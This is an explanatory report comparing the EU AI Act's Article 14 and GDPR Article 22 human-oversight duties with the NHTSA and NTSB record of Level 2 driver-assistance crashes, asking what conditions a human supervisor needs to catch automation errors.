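# Human-oversight requirements in AI law and the record of Level 2 driver assistance

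## What are human-oversight laws, and why compare them with driver assistance?

Human-oversight laws require that a person be able to monitor, correct or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or review its decisions. The two most prominent come from the European Union (EU). Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a general law on AI, requires builders of certain "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law, limits decisions that computers make about people without human involvement.

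An oversight duty of this kind is based on the expectation that a person will notice the machine's errors and correct them before they do harm. Oversight is effective if this happens often enough to reduce harm. It is nominal if the person supervising cannot in practice detect or correct the errors, and the duty may then do little more than provide someone to blame.

Ordinary drivers have used a similar arrangement for about a decade. Their cars steer and control their own speed, but the driver must keep watching and correct the car when it goes wrong. This arrangement has failed often enough, sometimes fatally, to raise the question of whether human-oversight laws could lead to the same failure in banks, hospitals and public offices.

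### Level 2 and Level 3

SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for the vehicle industry, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has adopted the scheme.

At Level 2, "partial driving automation", the system steers and controls speed while the human driver does everything else. *Unsafe At Any Level*, a critique of the scheme by researchers who study how people work with automation in aviation and the military, quotes the standard on the driver's duties. The driver supervises the system at all times, "intervenes as necessary to maintain safe operation of the vehicle", judges when it is appropriate to switch the system on or off, and must take over the whole driving task immediately whenever the situation requires it. In many cars, Level 2 combines adaptive cruise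 control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, with lane centring. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, stresses that a Level 2 system has no obligation to warn anyone of a problem, so the driver has to spot it.

At Level 3, "conditional driving automation", the system does all of the driving, including watching the road, but only in set conditions, such as on a certain kind of road below a certain speed. The driver may look away but must be ready to take back control in time when the system issues a transition demand, a signal that it is about to reach the limit of what it can handle. At Level 2, by contrast, the driver must notice unaided that something is wrong.

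The SAE standard states that "levels are assigned, rather than measured", and that they reflect the manufacturer's design intent. A car that stops at red lights and turns at junctions by itself (informally "Level 2+") is still Level 2 if its maker declares that a human supervisor remains responsible. Koopman notes that such a car might be hard to distinguish on the road from a Level 4 robotaxi. SAE also cautions that its scheme "imposes no requirements", so the Level 2 definition expects the driver to supervise but doesn't oblige anyone to make that supervision possible.

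### What the two laws cover

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. One is by its use. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates creditworthiness. The other way is through product-safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the laws in Annex I and needs a third-party safety assessment. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives medical devices, toys and lifts as examples.

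The Act divides most duties between two parties. The provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* text, is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. If a software company sells a credit-scoring tool to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that built the tool for itself would be both. The loan officer whom the bank assigns to oversee the scores is neither, and whether she can do so depends on choices made by the provider and the deployer. A private motorist in a Level 2 car is in a similar position, except that there is no deployer, because the definition excludes personal use.

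Broadly, the European Commission's *Article 14* text requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as an automatic refusal of credit might. It places no design duty on the machine's builder. The law allows exceptions, for instance where the person has given explicit consent or where the automated decision is necessary for a contract. In both cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

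The two articles therefore treat human involvement differently. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, real human involvement takes a decision outside the limit, because the decision no longer rests solely on the machine. Under the AI Act, human involvement does not change a system's classification. A legal note on Mondaq reports that the Commission takes this view explicitly in its 2026 draft guidelines, on the grounds that human involvement does not alter a system's purpose or field of use, so a high-risk system with a reviewer is still high-risk and oversight is one of the requirements its provider must meet. The GDPR thus gives a firm a reason to add a reviewer of some sort, which raises the question of how much reviewing that person really does.

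### When the high-risk duties apply

Article 14 is law, but its duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed the timetable in Article 113 of the AI Act. The sections on high-risk systems, including Article 14, now apply to the Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally scheduled, and to the Annex I products from 2 August 2028, twelve months later.

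A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

According to the recitals, the delay is partly due to missing technical standards. Under the Act, a provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching duty, so the standards will strongly influence what effective oversight means in practice. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development,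 so providers had no harmonised standard on human oversight. The new dates are still fixed because, as Legal 500 points out, the legislator did not tie them to the arrival of the standards.

Nobody can yet examine how Article 14 works in practice, but Level 2 driver assistance already has a record, which is one good reason to look at it.

### Deciding, monitoring and automation bias

Oversight can mean two different jobs. In one, the machine recommends and a person makes each decision. For example, a loan is neither granted nor refused until an officer decides. In the other, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Specialists often call these a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". A Level 2 driver is on the loop, because the car will keep going, even into a barrier, unless the driver intervenes.

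A person whose job is to decide fails by agreeing with a bad recommendation, while a person whose job is to monitor fails by doing nothing, which takes no effort and leaves no trace until the harm occurs. Article 14 covers both jobs, since it applies to systems that recommend decisions to people and to systems that someone may have to halt. Article 22 mainly concerns deciding. The line between the two jobs can blur, however. An officer who handles hundreds of files a day and can accept the machine's suggestion by pressing a button formally decides each case, but her work has become closer to the driver's monitoring.

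People in both jobs are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Unsafe At Any Level* describes it as a habit of disregarding contrary information, or never looking for it, after accepting the automated judgment as correct. Koopman uses "automation complacency" to mean that people who supervise well-behaved automation soon over-trust it and react more slowly when it fails. Automation bias in the first sense affects how people weigh evidence, while complacency affects how closely they watch. Both are forms of over-reliance, for which Article 14 uses the single term "automation bias".

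The effect grows as the machine improves, so people may supervise a safer machine less well. Researchers call this one of the "ironies of automation", after a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Koopman gives the example of a hypothetical car that stops at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, the driver will be ready to brake at every one, but if it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly any driver will be ready when it runs the thousandth.

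### The comparison as a testable claim

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine made this comparison while the AI Act was still a proposal. It began with the 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car struck 0.2 seconds after alerting its operator, and then objected that the Act presupposes systems that humans can oversee effectively. The rest of this report examines whether the comparison holds, and for which kinds of AI system.

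The car that killed Herzberg was a test vehicle with a company operator aboard, not a privately owned car. Her death is still relevant to Level 2 because the operator had the same task as a Level 2 driver, which was to watch a machine that mostly drives well and step in when it does not.

Comparing human oversight with driver assistance by what a supervisor needs is more precise than saying that people are bad at watching machines, which is too vague to be right or wrong. A supervisor can prevent harm from a particular error only if four conditions hold.

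To correct an error, a person must be able to see it. A driver can see a car drifting out of its lane, but can hardly judge how faded the lane markings may get before the camera can no longer detect them. Koopman argues that cars should enforce limits of that sort automatically. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only a risk score cannot tell that the system based it on someone else's file.

The person overseeing a system must pay attention to it. According to *Unsafe At Any Level*, engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot do this for long when monitoring is their only task, and the better the system works, the less there is to hold their attention.

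A person overseeing a system must have time to act. People need at least a fraction of a second to start responding after a problem becomes perceptible. Koopman puts this delay in the tens of seconds for complex situations that require thought, but an uneventful drive can turn into a fatal crash within a few seconds.

The person overseeing the system must have the power to act. A driver can brake and steer, but a junior caseworker with an "override" button may have to explain herself to her manager each time she uses it.

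All four conditions are necessary, so their failure rates compound. If each held for 90% of a system's errors, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 66% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the supervisor could still judge some of those wrongly. The conditions are not independent, though. For example, an inattentive person needs more time, so an interval that would otherwise have been long enough may be too short.

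The claim to test is that where a law puts a person in charge of an AI system without securing all four conditions, that person will catch too few errors to reduce harm much, as has happened with Level 2. The most important measure is the detection rate, the share of the system's errors that the overseer catches. It has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects, because an overseer who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate but be useless.

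There are good reasons to doubt the claim. Most high-risk systems in Annex III produce scores and recommendations, and a decision on a loan or job application can usually wait an hour. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for a design that people can oversee, which the SAE levels do not. Oversight also sometimes works, and the Parliament Magazine article itself cites British child-welfare staff who corrected bad algorithmic advice. However, a driver has undisputed control of the brake and usually a clear view of the road, while a reviewer may have neither comparable authority nor a comparable view of the case. If reviewers with ample time still let most of a system's errors through, time pressure cannot fully explain what happened in cars. If they catch most of them, the Level 2 record is much less informative about the law than about driving.

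## What does the Level 2 crash record show about human supervisors?

Two US agencies have examined Level 2 crashes in detail. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can press a manufacturer into a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes and issues nonbinding recommendations. Their files include second-by-second logs of what drivers did before a collision.

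### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation

Tesla's Autopilot, which the company classifies as Level 2, combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-centring function called Autosteer. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), the agency opened a preliminary inquiry in August 2021 into 11 crashes in which Teslas hit police or other first responders on or beside the road. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to a fuller "engineering analysis", EA22002, which it closed on 25 April 2024.

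By then its investigators had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use at the time or just before. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), they studied onboard video, event recorders and data logs for 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022. For the other 510, which Tesla reported between August 2022 and August 2023, they relied mainly on the company's written accounts, with video and logs for only some. They sorted the crashes as follows.

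| NHTSA's category, in plain words | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Early version of Full Self-Driving in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
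| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the case, NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three categories and set aside the other 489. More than half of the fatal crashes are in the second group, so the total of 956 is a poor measure of how often Autopilot or its supervisors failed.

The 211 frontal crashes bear most directly on supervision. They killed 14 people and injured at least 49. The injury count is probably higher, because NHTSA's table includes injuries only for the first batch of crashes. In 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in that batch, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was visible for more than ten. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car covers more than 300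 metres in ten seconds. The hazard was visible for two to five seconds in another 42 crashes, and for less than two seconds in the remaining eight.

Most drivers made little use of the time they had to react. In the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% either never steered or steered less than a second before impact. In a fatal crash at Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla at highway speed hit the side of an articulated lorry that was turning across its path. NHTSA's investigators inspected the car and the site and judged that an attentive driver could have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

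NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak "driver engagement system", which checks that the driver is paying attention, with loose limits on when and how drivers could use the automation. After comparing Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems, the agency called Tesla an industry outlier. It also criticised the name "Autopilot", which it thought could lead drivers to expect too much.

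The drivers' inattention did not excuse the manufacturer. NHTSA had already said in 2022 that misuse of a vehicle does not rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes that misuse foreseeable. On this view, a supervisor's failure to keep watching is partly a product fault, though this does not settle how courts divide the blame.

### Why hands on the wheel did not mean attention

At the time, Teslas monitored drivers mainly with a sensor that measured the small turning force, or torque, of a hand on the steering wheel. The car issued warnings if it detected no force for too long. But a driver can exert the same force while daydreaming or reading a message.

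NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the paper that opened EA22002, reports that in 37 of the 43 crashes with detailed logs, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second. That figure proves little by itself, since a startled driver may grab the wheel at the end. The 11 emergency-scene crashes with good data are stronger evidence. All 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel in the run-up to the impact, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before it. Where video existed, the scene would have been visible for eight seconds on average.

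Nine of the 11 cars gave no warning to pay attention until the final minute before the crash, and four of those gave none at all during the last spell of Autopilot use. NHTSA inferred that the drivers may have been complying with the system as Tesla designed it, which would mean they satisfied the car's attention checks while failing to supervise it.

The test was also lenient with drivers who failed it. In 2016 a Tesla driver died at Williston, Florida, in the first fatal Level 2 crash that the NTSB investigated. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of that trip and that the sensor had detected torque for a total of 25 seconds. It also describes a 2018 crash at Mountain View, California, in which the driver was playing a game on his phone. The NTSB urged manufacturers to find a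 better way of measuring attention than steering torque, and several turned to cameras that track the driver's eyes.

### What the camera recorded in two Ford crashes

The 2026 report mainly covers two crashes involving the Ford Mustang Mach-E, an electric car with a camera on the steering column that tracks the driver's head and gaze. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain mapped motorways. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car issues an alert. If the driver still doesn't look back, the alerts escalate, and eventually the car brakes by itself.

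On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford with Level 2 driver assistance hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph (120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Ford's driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station.

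The camera system alerted him twice, 29 seconds and eight seconds before the impact. During the last five seconds he looked at the screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances, none longer than 0.4 seconds. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

The driver monitoring system also classed him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence, and issued no alert. The five-second timer restarted whenever the camera detected a forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds, so a driver could in principle look away for nearly five seconds, glance up for a fifth of a second and repeat this indefinitely. The European car-rating programme Euro NCAP uses a stricter limit of ten seconds of looking away within any 30, which this driver had well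 exceeded.

The second crash happened in Philadelphia eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph through motorway roadworks with a 45 mph limit when it hit a stationary car, whose driver had stopped to help a motorist with a broken-down vehicle. Both motorists died. The Ford's driver had received one alert, 26 seconds before impact. The monitoring system recorded her gaze as fixed on the road ahead for the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence.

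A still image from the same camera, taken two seconds before the crash, shows her facing forward with what looks like a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another man sit in the same posture in another Mach-E and look at a phone in that position. The system consistently classed his gaze as directed at the windscreen, because the camera, mounted on the steering column, could not see an object between the wheel and the glass.

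Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact in either crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause in San Antonio was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which it traced to over-reliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the road as contributing factors. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by the phone. It again cited over-reliance, and it faulted Ford for letting the automation run at such a speed in roadworks.

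The NTSB acknowledged that Ford's camera was a better monitor than Tesla's torque sensor. But the camera tracked gaze direction and the sensor measured hand pressure, and a driver could produce either sign of attention without paying attention. The NTSB has since asked NHTSA to require monitors that meet tougher standards.

### The recall and the later Tesla investigations

Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023, while EA22002 was still open and after NHTSA had discussed its findings with the company. The recall applied to every model with any version of Autopilot. In the filing, Tesla accepted that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse by drivers. Its remedy was to make the warnings more effective and reduce "mode confusion", a driver's uncertainty about which functions are on.

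On the day NHTSA closed EA22002, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, to assess the remedy. The San Antonio crash is one reason to be cautious about warnings in general, although it involved a different manufacturer. That driver received two alerts within half a minute, and after the second he went back to looking mostly at the screen.

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver has the same duty to watch. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the agency opened an inquiry in October 2024 into how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, after four reports of crashes. About a year and a half later, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles. The agency found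 that the system failed to detect the poor visibility and did not alert drivers until just before impact. In several cases, the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla told NHTSA that a software update would have affected about a third of those crashes, but the agency reported failures both before and after updates. An engineering analysis can still end without a finding of defect, so these reports are not yet conclusions like those that closed EA22002. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second FSD inquiry into traffic violations such as driving through red lights.

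In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that NHTSA filings list one of the two systems as engaged in three more fatal US crashes. They also questioned how much the public can learn from heavily redacted federal records. These filings show that a company or other party reported the system as on, but not why the driver failed to prevent the crash.

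### What the crash files leave out

Crash files contain only the cases in which supervision failed. If a driver sees that the car has missed a stopped lorry and brakes in time, nobody opens a file. This makes it impossible to calculate a detection rate from crash records, however many there are. If a system makes 10,000 dangerous errors and drivers correct all but 100, the files will contain 100 failures. They will contain the same number if the system makes 100 errors and drivers correct none.

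Regulators could partly address this by comparing crashes with miles driven, but they lack the mileage data. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report how far people drive with these systems switched on. NHTSA never did so, and in 2026 the NTSB closed the recommendation, classifying NHTSA's response as unacceptable. Tesla publishes its own crash rates, usually as miles driven per crash in which an airbag or similar device deployed. But NHTSA found that only 18% of crashes reported to US police in 2021 involved airbag deployment, and that Tesla may miss even a severe crash if the impact damages the car's antenna or the car has no cell coverage.

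Comparisons between manufacturers are even less reliable. Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes that meet certain severity thresholds if a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. By December 2025 Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, while Ford had submitted 35. Much of this gap probably reflects how the companies learn of crashes, so a manufacturer that collects less data appears safer. Most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmitted. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

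Because of the 30-second window, a crash can count as a Level 2 crash even if the driver had already taken over. The driver can also override part of the system while it is on, as one did by pressing the accelerator in a 2026 Texas crash. We can learn little from such a case about whether people notice a machine's errors, because the dangerous input came from the driver.

When a driver is drunk or distracted, it is harder to tell how much driver assistance contributed to a crash. The NTSB estimated that the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. Drunk drivers often crash ordinary cars too. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving at least one drunk driver. The Philadelphia driver might well have hit the stopped cars without BlueCruise, and the NTSB's wording,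 "a combination of potentially interacting factors", leaves open how much each factor contributed. The San Antonio crash is easier to interpret because that driver showed no sign of intoxication or fatigue, had owned the car from new and had driven it more than 11,000 miles.

Still, drivers also glance at screens when driving manually, so blaming Level 2 requires evidence that they do it more when the system is on. Some evidence comes from outside the crash files. The NTSB cites several studies of everyday driving in which people handled phones and other devices more, and looked away from the road for longer, with Level 2 on than when driving manually. Part of the difference may be sensible, because drivers can choose to relax, or to switch the system on, when the road is easy. But in one comparison of two generations of a manufacturer's system, drivers did considerably more of these other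 things with the newer one, which could steer for longer without interruption. This fits the expectation that people supervise automation less carefully as it improves.

The most direct test is to compare crash rates with and without Level 2. A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, compared cars that had Level 2 capability with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. According to the NTSB's summary, it covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. After allowing for factors such as headlight quality and visibility, the study found no lower crash rate in the cars with Level 2. The IIHS concluded that these systems were conveniences and not safety features.

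If a machine that steers and a person who watches it together made a safer driver, the cars with Level 2 should have crashed less. The study didn't find that they crashed less, or that they crashed more. It compared cars by their equipment, which dilutes any effect if owners seldom switched the system on, and the vehicles are now old. The crash record is therefore good evidence of how supervision fails, but not of how often it does.

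### Which of the four conditions failed

A supervisor needs to be able to see the error, pay attention, have time to respond and have the power to act. Of these conditions, the crash record most clearly shows attention failing. Drivers with five or ten seconds of clear view and working brakes did nothing, which is hard to explain except by inattention. NHTSA's estimate rests on a judgment, made in hindsight, about when an attentive driver would have noticed the hazard. A brief look may not be enough when hazards are rare. The NTSB cites a 2022 laboratory study in which people watched short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed sudden and obvious hazards 57% of the time.

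The figures for the 109 crashes measure when the driver could see the obstacle, but the driver could not see that the car had failed to detect it. A driver who sees a stopped vehicle may well expect the car to brake, and researchers have found that people sometimes wait for it to do so. By a rough calculation, at the speed of the San Antonio crash, a gentle stop (at 0.3 g, or three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity) has to begin about 5.7 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, and full braking (at 1 g) about 1.7 seconds before. The Honda was in view for 12 seconds, but a driver who trusted the car would have seen nothing wrong for the first six, and would then have had about four seconds to notice that the car was not braking and react.

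That driver also had no easy way of knowing that the car would not slow down. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph if the sensors had never detected them moving, because signs and bridges might otherwise cause false braking. The owner's manual warned in general terms that the cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system, but it did not mention this limit. The hidden error in the FSD inquiry is similar, because a driver can see fog or glare but not that the car's cameras have lost the vehicle ahead.

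Lack of time alone explains a minority of the crashes in EA22002. In the eight frontal crashes with less than two seconds of warning, a driver could at best have reduced the damage. The 42 with two to five seconds are harder to judge. In the crashes on slippery roads, the car generally left its lane almost immediately after losing grip. The car's alerts gave little help. In 16 crashes at emergency or roadworks scenes, Autopilot disengaged on average less than one second before the first impact, so the driver was formally in sole charge only when it was too late for anyone to act.

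The 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, involved three of these failures. According to the NTSB's report, Uber's test car first detected Herzberg crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact but alerted the operator only at the last moment. The operator could not see that the system was failing to identify what it had detected, and she had been looking at her phone when she could have spotted Herzberg herself. The NTSB also criticised Uber for lacking adequate means to deal with complacency among its operators.

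Cars satisfy the condition of power best, since a driver can brake at any moment, but the controls did not always make it easy to share the driving. When drivers tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused lane-centring and resumed it automatically. NHTSA thought Autopilot's response could discourage drivers from taking part at all. It may also have contributed to the 111 crashes in which drivers seem to have cancelled Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on, apparently without realising that they alone were steering. The first batch included 55 of these crashes, 43 of which happened within five seconds of the cancellation.

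## What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act demand of the human overseer?

Article 14 places hardly any duty on the overseer. It sets out what the provider must enable the overseer to do. Some of the Tesla and Ford drivers passed their cars' attention checks without supervising the cars. Whether a reviewer who does the equivalent at a desk would satisfy Article 14 depends on how courts read a few of its words.

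### The five paragraphs

The general rule, in paragraph 1, is that providers must design high-risk systems so that "they can be effectively overseen by natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) while the systems are in use. This wording is from the European Commission's consolidated text, which shows no change to the article from the Digital Omnibus. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a study by legal scholars in Leuven, reads the rule alongside the Act's rules on risk management and concludes that oversight must be possible continuously, from first use until shutdown. It also finds that the Act leaves unclear how long a person should spend on an intervention and what should trigger one.

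Article 14(2) requires that oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The overseer is therefore a backstop, whereas a Level 2 driver is the main protection against the car's errors.

The paragraph also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the system's intended purpose. That purpose includes the conditions of use the provider has specified. If the instructions for a credit-scoring tool say that an officer examines every score, an officer who approves them all unread is arguably misusing it in a foreseeable way, and the provider should have planned for that. NHTSA similarly held that foreseeable misuse does not rule out a defect.

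Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. For example, a maker of credit software could hide the score until the loan officer has recorded her own view. It could instead advise the bank to have officers judge each file before seeing the score, but this works only if the bank follows the advice.

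Paragraph 4 describes what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and to monitor it so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) to remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system gives information or recommendations for decisions that people make;
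- (c) to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for doing so;
- (d) to decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Corrêa and colleagues sort these into capabilities to understand and capabilities to act. The five items also relate to three of the four conditions that a supervisor needs. Items (a) and (c) help a person see an error, (b) bears on attention, and (d) and (e) provide the power to act. None of them gives the person enough time, which is the fourth condition.

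Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the most concrete rule in the article because an inspector can check whether two people signed off.

How much protection the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of false matches get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the second person always agrees with the first, 20% still do. The true figure would probably be in between, because both people are likely to look at the same pair of images and know that the system has flagged a match.

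The two-person check does not apply to systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of this technology, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect. Article 14's other four paragraphs still apply.

### A result or only a capability?

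"Effectively overseen" sounds like a result, but it seems a provider could meet the "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" standard with a clear manual, a readable screen and a working override button, whatever the overseer does with them.

The wording gives the second reading a good deal of support. Paragraph 1 requires only that people "can" oversee the system effectively, and paragraph 2 requires only that oversight "aim" to reduce risk. The provider of a credit-scoring tool does not control how many files the bank gives each officer, so it would be harsh to hold the provider liable every time an officer misses an error. A provider can also cite the words "as appropriate and proportionate" to argue that some of the five capabilities matter little for its product. For example, a stop button adds little to a program that ranks CVs only on request.

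Engineers seem inclined to think a provider has met Article 14(4)(d) and (e) once the functions for intervening and stopping exist and work. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 requirements, 12 of them from Article 14. It classes only 27 of the 87, including eight of those 12, as directly addressing risks specific to AI, and most of the rest as duties about process or documentation. For items (d) and (e), the risks it lists are the "unavailability" of those functions. The four people who classified the requirements all had backgrounds in AI engineering or research and worked for the same institution, so their list is better evidence of how a builder would read the article than of how a court would.

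In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) defend the stricter reading of Article 14, in which effectiveness is the standard for legal assessment. They argue that the article explicitly requires oversight to be effective, and that this requirement would be meaningless if providers never had to find out whether their measures worked. On this reading, a system whose overseers regularly miss harmful errors breaches the article no matter how good its manual is.

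The two readings are closer than they look, because whether people can oversee a system effectively is a question of fact. One missed error would prove little, but if 95 out of 100 trained reviewers missed the same kind of error under the conditions the provider specified, the provider could hardly claim that they had been able to catch it. The most defensible reading is probably that ordinary overseers must be able to oversee the system effectively in realistic conditions. No court has had to decide this, since the duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

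### What the article does not set

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate for the overseer. It does not limit how many cases one person may handle or prescribe a way to test whether oversight works. A reviewer who has to clear 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and the article does not expressly forbid this. The Act does require providers to document the system's expected accuracy, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, but it requires no matching figure for the overseer.

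Corrêa and colleagues accept that such a broad law could not set a specific number of minutes, but argue that it could still have required the overseer to have sufficient time, given the features of the system. They also criticise the Act for ignoring the "hand-off problem", people's poor performance when they must suddenly take over from automation that usually works, as Level 2 drivers must.

They also object to item (c), which relies on tools that help people interpret the output. Research they cite found that people tend to treat an explanation as a general sign that the system is competent, without engaging with its content. An explanation can therefore increase trust in a malfunctioning system. If so, adding such tools to comply with (c) could worsen the over-reliance in (b).

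There is a case for leaving numbers out of Article 14, since a single detection rate for medical scanners, exam marking and border checks would be arbitrary, and some of these tasks have no agreed right answers to count errors against. EU product law also usually states general requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards.

Until concrete standards arrive, compliance is hard to judge. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* that without them "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". A company could defend whatever it had built as the best option available. The uncertainty could also deter small firms without a compliance department from using AI.

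### The draft guidelines and the missing standard

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) discuss human involvement only as it relates to whether a system is high-risk. Under the draft, having a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The draft treats oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

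Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system with an Annex III use if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, prepares material for a human assessment, or improves work a person has already completed. Systems that profile people can never qualify. Under the draft, the way people work with a system can help show that its task is limited enough to qualify. But according to the European Commission, a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

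Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in the exemptions. One ground for exemption covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review, but a person may still defer to a system that its provider intended only as support. Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify, and no authority checks before the product goes on sale. Article 14 does not apply to exempt systems, so its duty concerning automation bias does not cover these cases, where the provider has assumed that the human makes the decision.

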